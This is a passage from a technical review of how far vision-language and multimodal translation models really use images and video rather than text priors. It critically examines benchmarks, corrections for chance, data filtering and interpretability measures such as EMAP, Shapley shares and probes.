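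| Benchmark | Model | No image | With image | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
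| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Across these nine results, the correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%. That is still high for questions meant to test vision, so the main finding holds, though less strongly.

Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate with images and the least accurate without them on every benchmark. On the two medical benchmarks, the accuracy it gained from images was greater than its accuracy without them, even before any correction. This contradicts the statement that the gain was smaller in every case. The figures without images come from the later part of the paper, so they may be from a different run.

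The correction is rough. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the others will get 50% right, and the formula counts it as having worked out a third of the answers. If the wording makes a model more likely to choose a wrong option, k can be negative.

### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each of the three benchmarks.

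Luck also explains much of this. If three models guess independently among four options, all three will be wrong on (3/4)³, or 42%, of the questions. B-Clean would therefore delete 58% of a benchmark even if none of its questions could be answered from the text. With five options, it would delete 49%. The actual shares are well above these. Probably many of the deleted questions could be answered from the text, and many others were good questions that a model guessed correctly. The more models a researcher compares, the more good questions B-Clean deletes.

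The remaining questions are also a biased sample. All three models got them wrong without images, so they include an unusual number whose wording points to a wrong answer, and perhaps some with a faulty answer key. After B-Clean, accuracy with images on MicroVQA fell from 61.5–68.8% to 15.4–23.2%, about what guessing among five options would give. This could mean that the models get almost no information from microscope images, or equally that B-Clean left mostly misleading questions.

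GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks after the cleaning. The new gaps are one point on roughly 430 questions and two points on roughly 510, too small to show which model is better. Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean scores are relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning.

### What a correct answer without the image proves

If a model answers a question correctly without the image more often than chance, the question is text-sufficient for that model. The model may still use the image when it has one. For example, if a model is asked "What color is the banana?" without an image, "yellow" is a good guess. Given a photograph of a green banana, the same model may answer "green". Given a photograph of a yellow banana, it will answer "yellow" whether or not it uses the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) notes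 that nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer given with the image depended on it.

A model may answer a question without the image because it has clues that an ordinary reader lacks. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned the benchmark's patterns, or some of its questions, during training. A person might find the same questions impossible without the picture.

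Researchers who study text had already tested this inference. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Models can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose items that simple models could solve this way and edited the rest of the text so that the right answer changed. For example, they changed the setting of a scene with a girl and an ox from a green field to the Sahara, which made "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true instead of false.

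Srikanth and Rudinger then tested RoBERTa, a language model trained on the original, flawed data, on 600 edited items. It got between 75% and 90% right for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the eighth. If it had relied on the second sentence alone, it would have kept giving the old answers. They conclude that success with only part of the input is only a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the rest.

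*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that an item can be unsolvable from half of its input and still have a trivial shortcut in the whole. In their data, premises with the word "camera" often went with false statements that a child was crying, probably because people smile for cameras. A model needs both sentences to spot this combination, but it can do so without understanding either one. A translation model that associates green photographs with *taupe* uses the same kind of shortcut.

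Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that removing an input gives the model something unlike its training data, so its answers may change for that reason alone. They prefer to replace the input with one from another item, as Elliott did with photographs. On the paired VQA questions, a random replacement picture changed the answers of two older models, BLIP (65.1% of the time) and ViLT (63.6%).

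The models may still have used the picture in the remaining third of cases, because some questions have the same answer for an unrelated picture. In a hand check of 25 questions with swapped pictures, the right answer to 4 was still "no". A changed answer shows only that the picture affected the model's answer, not that the model used the picture correctly.

### Questions that models can't answer blind

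Models don't always score well without images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images with their questions from 21 public datasets. Six open models, with roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters, answered 40% to 69% of the questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

Several differences could explain the contrast with the 70% to 80% that Asadi and colleagues report. Their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects, which models can often answer through knowledge and elimination, and they tested much larger models. Singla and colleagues had a language model judge the answers. Their models would also probably have scored higher than 5% to 9% if they had guessed whenever a question allowed only a few answers. Some may have declined to answer, which would count as wrong. In that case, the drop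 in scores would overstate how little the questions reveal. The researchers didn't run the no-image test on the commercial models.

Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder questions for each image. Accuracy fell most on the questions that Gemini wrote from the image without seeing the original question. Phi-4 Multimodal dropped from 49.8% to 10.0%. The paper treats this drop as a first sign that models rely on the wording. Its own no-image results make that unlikely, since models answered less than 10% of the original questions correctly from the wording alone. The new questions are probably just harder, as the paper's difficulty ratings also indicate. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, scored 42.0% on them, more than any other model in the test, which contradicts the paper's statement that all open models fall behind.

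In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of removing images can depend on the type of question, even within one dataset. They trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on questions about frames from videos of gallbladder operations, then removed the images. Its score fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 on questions about what an instrument is doing, and from 52.6 to 47.8 on questions about what the instrument is acting on. Surgeons use each instrument for a few purposes, so a model can often guess the answer to "What action is the bipolar performing?" from the instrument's name.

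By the argument above, this shows only that the model can answer the questions from the text alone. But Shin and colleagues also tested it with the image kept and the instrument's name replaced by a pointer, such as a red box, an arrow or "the tool used by the operator's right hand". The score for actions fell to 29.7 and the score for targets to 36.9. If the model had been reading the action from the image, removing the name should have changed its score little. The drop is therefore evidence that the model relied on the text even when it had the image.

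Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the model had learned only from questions that contained the names, and boxes and arrows were new to it. Boxes and arrows produced larger drops than verbal descriptions did, although they show the location more precisely. Other question types gave the opposite result. On questions about where one anatomical structure lies relative to another, the model scored 20.3 with the image and no names, but 11.1 with the names and no image.

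### Teaching models to decline

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) attribute the invented answers to training. They prove that using the image can lower a model's average training loss by at most the conditional mutual information between answer and image given the question, the measure from the first section. When most answers are predictable from the question, this limit is close to zero, so training barely favors a model that uses the image over one that ignores it. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the model isn't taught how to respond to them.

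Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, first trains part of the model to match questions with the right images. It then shows the model each question four times, with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. The correct response to the last three is to decline. They applied TIDE to ten open models, some several times with different random seeds. Before the training, the models answered between 45% and 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images as if the image fitted the question. This fell to between 3% and 18% afterwards.

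The table shows what different training examples do to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the second stage alone. The first three columns of figures are mirage rates:

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Declined with the right image | Correct with the right image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
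| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Right images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Ordinary training on matching images made the model more accurate but also made it answer almost any question. Training with blank images taught it to recognise blank images but little else. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions didn't help much either, so the model apparently needs training on mismatched images to learn to reject them.

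The drawback is that the model also declines to answer when it has the right image. With the full method, it did so in 3.5% to 25% of cases, depending on the random seed. One version of InternVL3-8B declined in 44% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The mirage rates are probably too high, because human labelers agreed with only about 60% of the judging model's mirage labels.

Learning to decline didn't make the models noticeably better at using images. Over four runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered between 45.7% and 52.6% of the questions correctly with the right image, compared with 47.0% before. On HallusionBench, which uses paired images to test whether answers depend on what is visible, it scored 56.7%, compared with 56.2% before. Most of the remaining mistakes involved wrong images from the same field. A model can reject a blank image without reading the question, but to reject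 the wrong patient's X-ray it has to check the image against the question.

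## Tests on video

A photograph can show what a word refers to, but some ambiguities depend on how a scene changes. The Chinese verb *jiè* covers both lending and borrowing, so the same sentence can mean either "She lent him a book" or "She borrowed a book from him". A video played in the right order shows which is meant, because it shows who had the book first. A photograph of the book between their hands fits both readings, and so do the video's frames in random order, since the book passes through the same positions either way.

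Researchers can find out what a model takes from a video by giving it a little more each time and measuring what each step adds:

| Input | What the step adds | Settles "mole"? | Settles *jiè*? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text alone | The language prior | No | No |
| One frame | People, objects and setting | Yes | No |
| Several frames, shuffled | Things visible only at other moments | Yes | No |
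| Full video | Direction of movement and order of events | Yes | Yes |

In the earlier notation, let V be the video, S the same frames without their order, and F one frame picked at random. The information in the video then splits into three parts:

I(Y;V|X) = I(Y;F|X) + I(Y;S|X,F) + I(Y;V|X,S)

If both readings of *jiè* are equally likely, the first two terms are zero and the last is one bit. For "mole", a clear frame already provides the whole bit.

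The results of these steps are harder to interpret with a real model. Several frames may help only because one of them shows the right object. A model trained on ordinary videos may also do badly on shuffled frames because they differ from its training data, even if the order doesn't matter for the answer. Most studies have tested only some of the steps.

### Ambiguous subtitles whose clips don't help

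In *VISA*, Li, Shimizu and colleagues (2022) collected 39,880 ambiguous Japanese subtitles from films and television, each with an English translation and a silent ten-second clip. They used a dictionary to find subtitles containing words with several senses, then asked three crowd workers whether each subtitle was ambiguous. Of the subtitles on which at least two workers agreed, 69% were judged unambiguous. About 13% were judged ambiguous because of a word's senses, and 12% because the speaker had left out a subject or object, as Japanese speakers often do.

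In one example of an omitted subject, the scene shows a woman and a man with a gun. The missing word is "I" if the man is speaking and "you" if the woman is. Without sound, a viewer has to see whose lips are moving to tell who is speaking, and a single frame may not show that.

The team trained one text-only system and three that also received the clip, as motion features from an action-recognition network, as spatial features (objects and their layout), or as both:

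| System | Word senses, BLEU | Word senses, Meteor | Omissions, BLEU | Omissions, Meteor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only | 7.71 | 24.67 | 5.58 | 18.54 |
| Motion | 7.09 | 22.81 | 5.97 | 20.09 |
| Spatial | 6.99 | 22.33 | 5.99 | 19.76 |
| Both | 7.40 | 22.33 | 5.63 | 20.10 |

The clips helped with omissions but worsened the translation of words with several senses. Neither result is strong evidence about disambiguation, because all the scores are very low and the systems evidently translated badly overall. The tests also didn't include mismatched clips, so regularisation could explain some of the gain on omissions.

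Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the clips. Films tend to show the speaker's face, not the thing the speaker is talking about, so the video may not resolve an ambiguous subtitle. A follow-up paper, *Video-Helpful Multimodal Machine Translation* (2023), introduced a dataset with a test set of ambiguous subtitles whose videos do help, and found that visual information improved translation.

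### BigVideo

*BigVideo* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is much larger, with 4.5 million English–Chinese subtitle pairs and 9,981 hours of video from YouTube and the Chinese platform Xigua. Professional annotators removed test subtitles unrelated to their videos and divided the rest into 877 that are ambiguous and 1,517 that can be translated from the text alone.

One subtitle from a badminton lesson reads "Clear shot could also get you used to the air flow of the courts." In badminton, a "clear" is a high, deep shot. The text-only system translated "shot" as a camera shot and "courts" as law courts. The system with video correctly translated "shot" as a stroke and "courts" as sports courts, but still translated "clear" as "distinct".

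The table compares systems trained only on BigVideo. The COMET scores come from an older version of the metric and are on a different scale from those in earlier sections. The last column covers 745 ambiguous terms that the annotators marked.

| System | Ambiguous, BLEU | Ordinary, BLEU | Ambiguous, COMET | Ordinary, COMET | Terms correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only | 43.59 | 44.19 | 33.06 | 39.77 | 23.0% |
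| Gated Fusion, frames averaged | 44.12 | 44.45 | 34.47 | 39.85 | 23.7% |
| Selective attention, frames averaged | 44.20 | 44.51 | 34.84 | 40.59 | 23.7% |
| Frames in order | 44.10 | 44.37 | 34.75 | 40.08 | 24.3% |
| Motion features | 44.12 | 44.26 | 34.99 | 39.44 | 24.1% |
| Frames in order, plus matching task | 44.48 | 44.40 | 35.76 | 39.54 | 25.0% |

The matching task in the last row trains the system to tell a subtitle's own video from other videos. That system gains 0.89 BLEU and 2.70 COMET on ambiguous items, while on ordinary items it gains 0.21 BLEU and loses 0.23 COMET. We would expect this pattern if the video helps with meaning, since regularisation alone should help both kinds of item. The gains remained larger on ambiguous items when the researchers first trained the systems on another 20.4 million sentence pairs without video. The system then gained 0.73 BLEU and 3.02 COMET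 on ambiguous items, while on ordinary items it gained 0.17 BLEU and lost 0.04 COMET.

In a swap test, the wrong video lowered every score, and it lowered BLEU and COMET more on the ambiguous items.

The effect is still small. The gain of two percentage points is about 15 more correct terms out of 745. The measure misses some correct terms because it gives no credit for synonyms of the annotated wording, but human judges also saw little difference. On 100 ambiguous sentences, they preferred the system with video 19.4% of the time and the text-only one 15.3%, and called the rest ties.

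### Does the order of the frames matter?

Kang and colleagues' comparison includes something close to a shuffled-frame control, although they didn't shuffle the frames. For Gated Fusion and selective attention, they averaged the features of all the frames. An average is the same in any order, so these two systems get no information about which frame came first. The "frames in order" system receives the frames as a sequence with their positions marked.

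On ambiguous items, the three systems are within 0.1 BLEU and 0.4 COMET points of each other. Having the frames in order helped correct perhaps four or five more terms out of 745. Features from a network trained to recognise actions did no better than the frame features. So on BigVideo, nearly all the benefit of video seems to come from what the frames show, regardless of their order.

One explanation is that a single frame is usually enough to resolve the ambiguous terms. It can distinguish a sports court from a law court, or show that the "chip" in "That's a good chip" is a tortilla chip. The systems may also be bad at using motion, and this test set can't rule that out.

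Motion features did beat frame features on VaTex, the set of video descriptions, many of them about human actions. They scored 35.15 BLEU and 15.65 COMET, against 34.84 and 12.44 for frame features. But the text-only system scored 35.01 and 15.32, so motion features improved only slightly on text alone, while frame features did worse. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that noise worked about as well as video on VaTex.

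### Systems that choose when to look

If most subtitles don't need their video, and one frame is enough for many of the others, a translation system can save computation by choosing which frames to process, if any. SHIFT, a system from 2025, translates either from the text alone or with a selected key frame. Wang and colleagues point out that it makes this choice only after encoding the candidate frames, so it still does much of the visual processing.

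*DART* (Guan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a multimodal language model when to translate directly and when to reason about visual cues first. Guan describes a reward that differs depending on whether such cues are present. The team keeps only training examples whose video matters for the translation, because training can collapse when the videos are irrelevant. They tested DART on VaTex and on TriFine, a Chinese–English dataset with separate general and ambiguous subsets, and report better translations with less computation.

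This approach suits terms such as "court" and "chip", but a system that passes on at most one frame can't resolve the ambiguity of *jiè*, no matter which frame it picks.

### Video questions answered without the video

Question answering about video might seem safer from language priors, because a question can concern events spread over many minutes. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, tested this on three benchmarks. VideoMME covers general video understanding, VideoMMMU expert lectures and similar material, and MMVU university-level knowledge. They gave 17 models only the questions and answer options:

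| Model, without video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (a text-only model) | 45.0% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

The paper concludes that 40–60% of the questions don't need the video, but that range includes lucky guesses. After the previous section's correction for chance, the share is 44–57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31–47% for GPT-5.

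The VideoMME paper checked for this problem and reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored under 15% without the video. That is well below chance, which should have been a warning. The model was refusing to answer, and when Zhang and colleagues told it to guess instead, it scored 41.4%.

They sort the questions that models can answer blind into four kinds:

- **Wording.** The question gives the answer away. Asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, a model can pick "It becomes more colorful".
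- **Outside knowledge.** A person climbing down a cliff probably relies on a rope.
- **Elimination.** If the options for where someone pours cooking oil are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok, only the wok makes sense.
- **Imagined content.** Asked what the cat in the video is doing, a model pictures a typical cat and answers that it is grooming itself, which happens to be right.

The kinds overlap, since imagining a typical cat also takes outside knowledge. The distinction is still useful to question writers, who can reword a question or replace a silly option but can't remove what a model has learned about ropes. Newer models have also learned more.

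Zhang and colleagues also compared scores with and without video for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Gemini Pro. The larger or newer model did better on text alone, but the accuracy gained by adding video often stayed the same or fell. The researchers infer that most of the apparent progress in video understanding is progress in language.

The gain from video can stay flat even as models use the video better, because a higher text-only score leaves less room for the video to help. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 39.2% on VideoMME without video and 62.3% with 64 frames. The frames add 23 points out of a possible 61, or 38% of what was left. A model that scored 58.2% without video and also gained 23 points would gain 55% of what was left. A flat gain still shows that a rising benchmark score is poor evidence of better use of the video.

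### Retraining on questions that need the picture

The same shortcuts occur in training data. Video-R1-260K is a popular set of 263,071 questions, some about videos and some about still images. GPT-5-mini answered 30.9% of them correctly without seeing the video or image. Zhang and colleagues removed those questions and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 69.1%. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour the better ones. The table shows average accuracy on the three benchmarks. "Filtered questions" in the last two columns are those that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer without the video or image.

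| Training | All questions, 16 frames | All questions, 64 frames | Filtered questions, 16 frames | Filtered questions, 64 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.6% | 57.2% | 42.9% | 46.3% |
| Full dataset | 52.0% | 53.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| Filtered dataset | 56.8% | 59.5% | 45.2% | 47.9% |

The headline gain of 6.2 points compares filtered training (59.5%) with training on the full dataset (53.3%). Most of that gap exists because training on the full dataset made the model worse. Filtered training improved on the original model by only 2.3 points.

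The cause of the damage is also less clear than the paper suggests. Two thirds of the 6.2 points come from MMVU, where the model trained on the full data fell from 62.6% to 53.2%. The scores for the full dataset are identical to those the paper lists for Video-R1, an existing model that had supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model trained on the filtered data started directly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A version of Qwen with supervised training alone also scored low on MMVU, at 55.4%, so the supervised training may have caused much of the drop. Zhang and colleagues report no run on a random 69.1% of the data, which would show whether it matters which questions they remove.

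When the original model is the comparison, their figures don't support their argument that filtered training helps a model benefit from additional frames. On the filtered questions, going from 16 to 64 frames adds 3.4 points for the original model and 2.7 for the retrained one. Filtering probably does some good, since the retrained model is more accurate at every number of frames, but there is little sign that it changed how the model uses additional frames.

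The original model's scores also give a partial version of the ladder. It averages 39.2% on the three benchmarks without video, 54.6% with 16 frames and 57.2% with 64, so 16 frames give most of the improvement that 64 do. How much of that improvement depends on the order of the frames is unknown.

### Questions about movement

*SAW-BENCH* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow the movement of the person wearing the camera, which a still image rarely shows. Volunteers wearing camera glasses walked set routes and recorded 786 videos without sound. The 2,071 multiple-choice questions cover, for example, the shape of the route or how to get back to the start. In the table, the two controls and the next column all use GPT-5.2. In one control, the model gets no video. In the other, it gets only a description that GPT-5.2 wrote after watching the video.

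| Questions | Chance | No video | Description | GPT-5.2, video | Gemini 3 Flash, video | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 27.5% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 41.0% | 53.9% | 91.6% |
| Direction from start to end | 25.9% | 23.0% | 20.6% | 25.8% | 41.1% | 89.4% |
| Shape of the route | 21.4% | 36.6% | 41.6% | 50.6% | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Way back to the start | 27.5% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 93.0% |
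| What changed in the scene | 28.0% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 88.5% |

Models can infer little about the answers from the wording of the questions here, probably because the researchers asked the same standard questions about many different videos. The gains from video are therefore much easier to interpret than those on VideoMME.

A written description of the video does not help overall, although descriptions of still images worked well on CoMMuTE and VAGUE. A general description may name the objects in a scene but leave out the turns someone takes on a walk.

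The questions about the way back come closest to testing order. Each answer is a series of movements, so a model has to know which way the person turned and when. The video raises GPT-5.2's score on these questions by 21 points, which suggests that the model extracts some information about movement. But it scores at chance, even with the video, on the largest group of questions, which ask about the direction from start to end.

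When someone walks in a straight line while looking around, models often mistake head turns for turns in the path. People watching the video rarely do. The models evidently detect the change in view but attribute it to the wrong movement.

### The missing paired test

None of these questions is an ambiguous sentence. SAW-Bench shows that current models can use movement to some extent, and BigVideo shows that older translation systems used frames to choose between word senses. There seems to be no published test of whether a current model would use movement to choose between "lent" and "borrowed". The readings that Berzak and colleagues filmed in 2015 don't provide one, since many of them, such as who has the bag, are visible in one frame.

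Such a test would be simple to build. Researchers could film a book changing hands, which looks natural in both directions, and play the clip forwards for one reading and backwards for the other. Both versions contain the same frames, so a model that ignored their order would score 50%, just as a model that ignores the pictures does on CoMMuTE. For actions that look unnatural in reverse, such as pouring water, researchers would have to film each reading separately and match the frames as closely as they could.

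## Measurements inside the models

Researchers often can't tell from an answer alone whether it came from the picture or the wording. They can swap the picture to test whether it affects the answer, but this doesn't show how the model combined it with the sentence. So they also measure things that users never see, such as the scores a model gives to every possible answer and the vectors it computes along the way. One example is the gate values in Wu and colleagues' translation models, which showed that the gates were nearly closed, but most models don't have such gates.

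### Taking out the interaction

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested whether a model combines text and picture or only adds up what each suggests separately. In an additive model, the score of an answer is one number that depends on the text t plus one that depends on the picture v:

f(t, v) = g(t) + h(v)

Text and picture interact if the picture's effect on the score depends on the sentence, rather than being the same for every sentence.

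Suppose a system has to translate "The player on the left is tired" and "The player on the right is tired" into German, and each sentence can come with either of two photographs of a man and a woman. German requires *Spieler* for the man and *Spielerin* for the woman. The table shows the score for *Spielerin* minus the score for *Spieler*, from a model that gets all four cases right:

| | Woman on the left, man on the right | Man on the left, woman on the right |
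| --- | --- | --- |
| The player on the left is tired | +2 | −2 |
| The player on the right is tired | −2 | +2 |

No additive model can translate all four pairings of sentence and photograph correctly. Let the two sentences contribute a and b, and the two photographs c and d. The correct translations require a + c and b + d to be positive, so a + b + c + d must be positive. They also require a + d and b + c to be negative, so the same sum must be negative, which is impossible.

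Hessel and Lee's method, EMAP, finds the additive model closest to a trained one. It runs the trained model on every text with every picture in the test set, including pairs that don't belong together. The new score for text i with its own picture is

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

which is the text's average over all pictures, plus the picture's average over all texts, minus the overall average. In the example, every row and column averages zero, so all four new scores are zero and the model can only guess. If accuracy falls after this step, the interaction was helping the model get answers right.

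Resolving ambiguity generally requires interaction because the sentence determines which part of the picture matters, but some word senses are an exception. For "mole", the sentence can rule out every French word except *taupe* and *grain de beauté*, and a lawn in the picture can raise the score of *taupe* regardless of the sentence. Adding these two effects gives the right translation. A model could therefore do well on many CoMMuTE items without interaction in this sense, but not on sentences like those about the players.

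Hessel and Lee first tested the method on artificial data that require combining the two inputs, where it lowered one model's accuracy from 99.6% to 49.4%, about chance. They then applied it to LXMERT, a vision-and-language model from 2019. On Goyal and colleagues' paired VQA questions, the model's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%, so it was combining the questions with the pictures. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4%.

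Results were very different on seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. In six of them, removing the interaction lowered the best model's score by at most 0.2 points. On one sentiment task, a model capable of interaction scored 80.9% with its interaction and 80.7% without it. A simple additive model scored 76.1%, so nearly all of the better model's lead came from something other than interaction. Similarly, some multimodal translation systems beat text-only ones even with noise as input.

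EMAP needs a fixed list of answers and N² runs of the model for N examples, and many of those runs use mismatched pairs of text and picture unlike anything in training. If accuracy doesn't fall under EMAP, that doesn't show the model ignored the pictures, since it may have scored the picture and the text separately and added the scores.

More recent studies measure interaction with partial information decomposition, which splits the information that text and picture provide about the model's output into four parts. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives the formula, here with X for the text as before:

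I(X,V;Y) = R + U_X + U_V + S

R is the information that both inputs provide, U_X is what only the text provides, U_V is what only the picture provides, and S, the synergy, is what only the two together provide. In the example of the players, neither the sentence nor the photograph alone gives any information about the gender, but together they provide one bit, all of it synergy. The conditional mutual information from the first section, I(Y;V|X), equals U_V + S.

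*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates these parts for 20 VLMs on six benchmarks. Some benchmarks depend mostly on synergy and others mostly on the text alone, even when they are meant to test similar things. For example, POPE and Reefknot both test whether models report things that aren't in the picture, but POPE involves more synergy and Reefknot relies more on the text. High synergy doesn't mean the answers are right, because Y is the model's output.

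### Dividing the credit

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, measured what share of a model's output comes from the text and what share from the picture. They didn't want to rely on accuracy, because a model can use the picture and still be wrong. Their method uses Shapley values, which economists developed to divide a payoff fairly among players who cooperate. Here the players are the n pieces of the input (words or word pieces, and patches of the picture), and the payoff is the model's score. The Shapley value of piece j is

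φⱼ = Σ_S w(S) × [score(S and j) − score(S)]

where S runs over all sets of the other pieces and the researchers hide everything outside the set. The weight w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! makes this the average effect of adding piece j, over every order in which the pieces could arrive. Because the number of sets grows exponentially, the researchers use a random sample of them. The text's share is then

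text share = Σ |φⱼ| over the text / Σ |φⱼ| over text and picture

On VALSE, a benchmark in which a model has to tell a correct caption from one with a small error, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. The main finding is that some models rely more on text and others more on images, whereas earlier studies had each found that all the models they tested relied more on the same one.

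The shares had no correlation with accuracy. On one kind of counting question, LXMERT preferred the right caption 69.2% of the time, and on a harder kind 42.6%, but its text share hardly moved (47.3% and 46.4%). A small calculation shows why. Treat the text and the picture as one piece each, and let the score be the model's score for the right answer:

| Model | Neither input | Text only | Picture only | Both | Text share |
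| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combines the inputs correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 50% |
| Combines the inputs wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 50% |
| Adds separate contributions | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 50% |

All three have the same text share. The first two differ only in the sign of their Shapley values, and taking absolute values removes that difference. The third has no interaction. A share therefore measures sensitivity, not correct use, and can't show whether the model resolved anything by combining the two inputs.

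In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) removed one input and measured how well a model predicted the other. They tested five models, including LXMERT, that had learned to fill gaps in captions and pictures. In one test, the models predicted a masked phrase, such as "girl", with the picture intact, with the matching object removed, or with no picture. In the other, they predicted the kind of object in a hidden region, with or without the caption.

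Removing the picture made the models up to 25% worse at predicting words, while removing the caption made them only 1% to 10% worse at predicting objects. Without pictures, the models predicted words less well than a text-only model trained on the same captions, so they had come to depend on the pictures. Removing only the matching object worsened word prediction much less than removing the whole picture, perhaps because the models could infer the object from the rest of the scene. The researchers suspect that the captions helped so little because software had labelled the objects, often wrongly, and a caption doesn't help a model predict a wrong label.

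These results concern how models fill gaps, and the asymmetry doesn't mean pictures matter more than text in general. Using an earlier method, researchers swapped the text or the picture, measured how much accuracy dropped, and found that LXMERT relied more on text when answering questions. Parcalabescu and Frank put its text share at 51.5% on such questions, but at 35.5% when it judged whether ordinary captions matched their pictures. Whether a model relies on text seems to depend as much on the task and the measure as on the model.

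These models are all old, and they mostly score or classify inputs instead of writing answers. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, repeated their analysis on VLMs that generate text. The text contributed more than the picture in every model and task. The picture contributed more when the models explained an answer than when they gave one, and most when they reasoned before answering. This fits the mixed but often positive results of having models describe the picture before they translate, though the picture's contribution could also be larger because a model misread it.

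### Predicting from internal states whether the picture mattered

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a model's answer from the vectors inside the model. *Mirage Probes* applies probes to the "mirages" that Asadi and colleagues found when they withheld images. It aims to detect answers that don't depend on the image even when the model has one.

The output doesn't show whether the model used the image, so the researchers used a substitute label, based on running each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer a mirage. If, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer, they labelled its answer with the image as not a mirage. They left out the remaining cases.

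A probe might learn to recognise the topic of a question instead of anything about the use of the image. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage and another didn't, with the same image. They also trained a control classifier that saw only the words of the response. The table shows how often each classifier was right on three benchmarks combined, using the vectors that the model passes from layer to layer:

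| Model | Training examples | Linear probe, image present | Probe on the difference between the two runs | Words of the response only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Paired wordings | 72.2% | 91.8% | 64.9% |
| | All examples | 71.4% | 92.1% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Paired wordings | 61.2% | 77.4% | 52.2% |
| | All examples | 59.0% | 84.4% | 72.8% |

With paired wordings, the linear probe beats the control by seven to nine points, so the vectors seem to contain some information that the words of the response don't. When all examples are included, the control does better than the probe, by up to 14 points for Qwen. The abstract's claim that a text-only classifier can't recover the signal is true only of the paired wordings.

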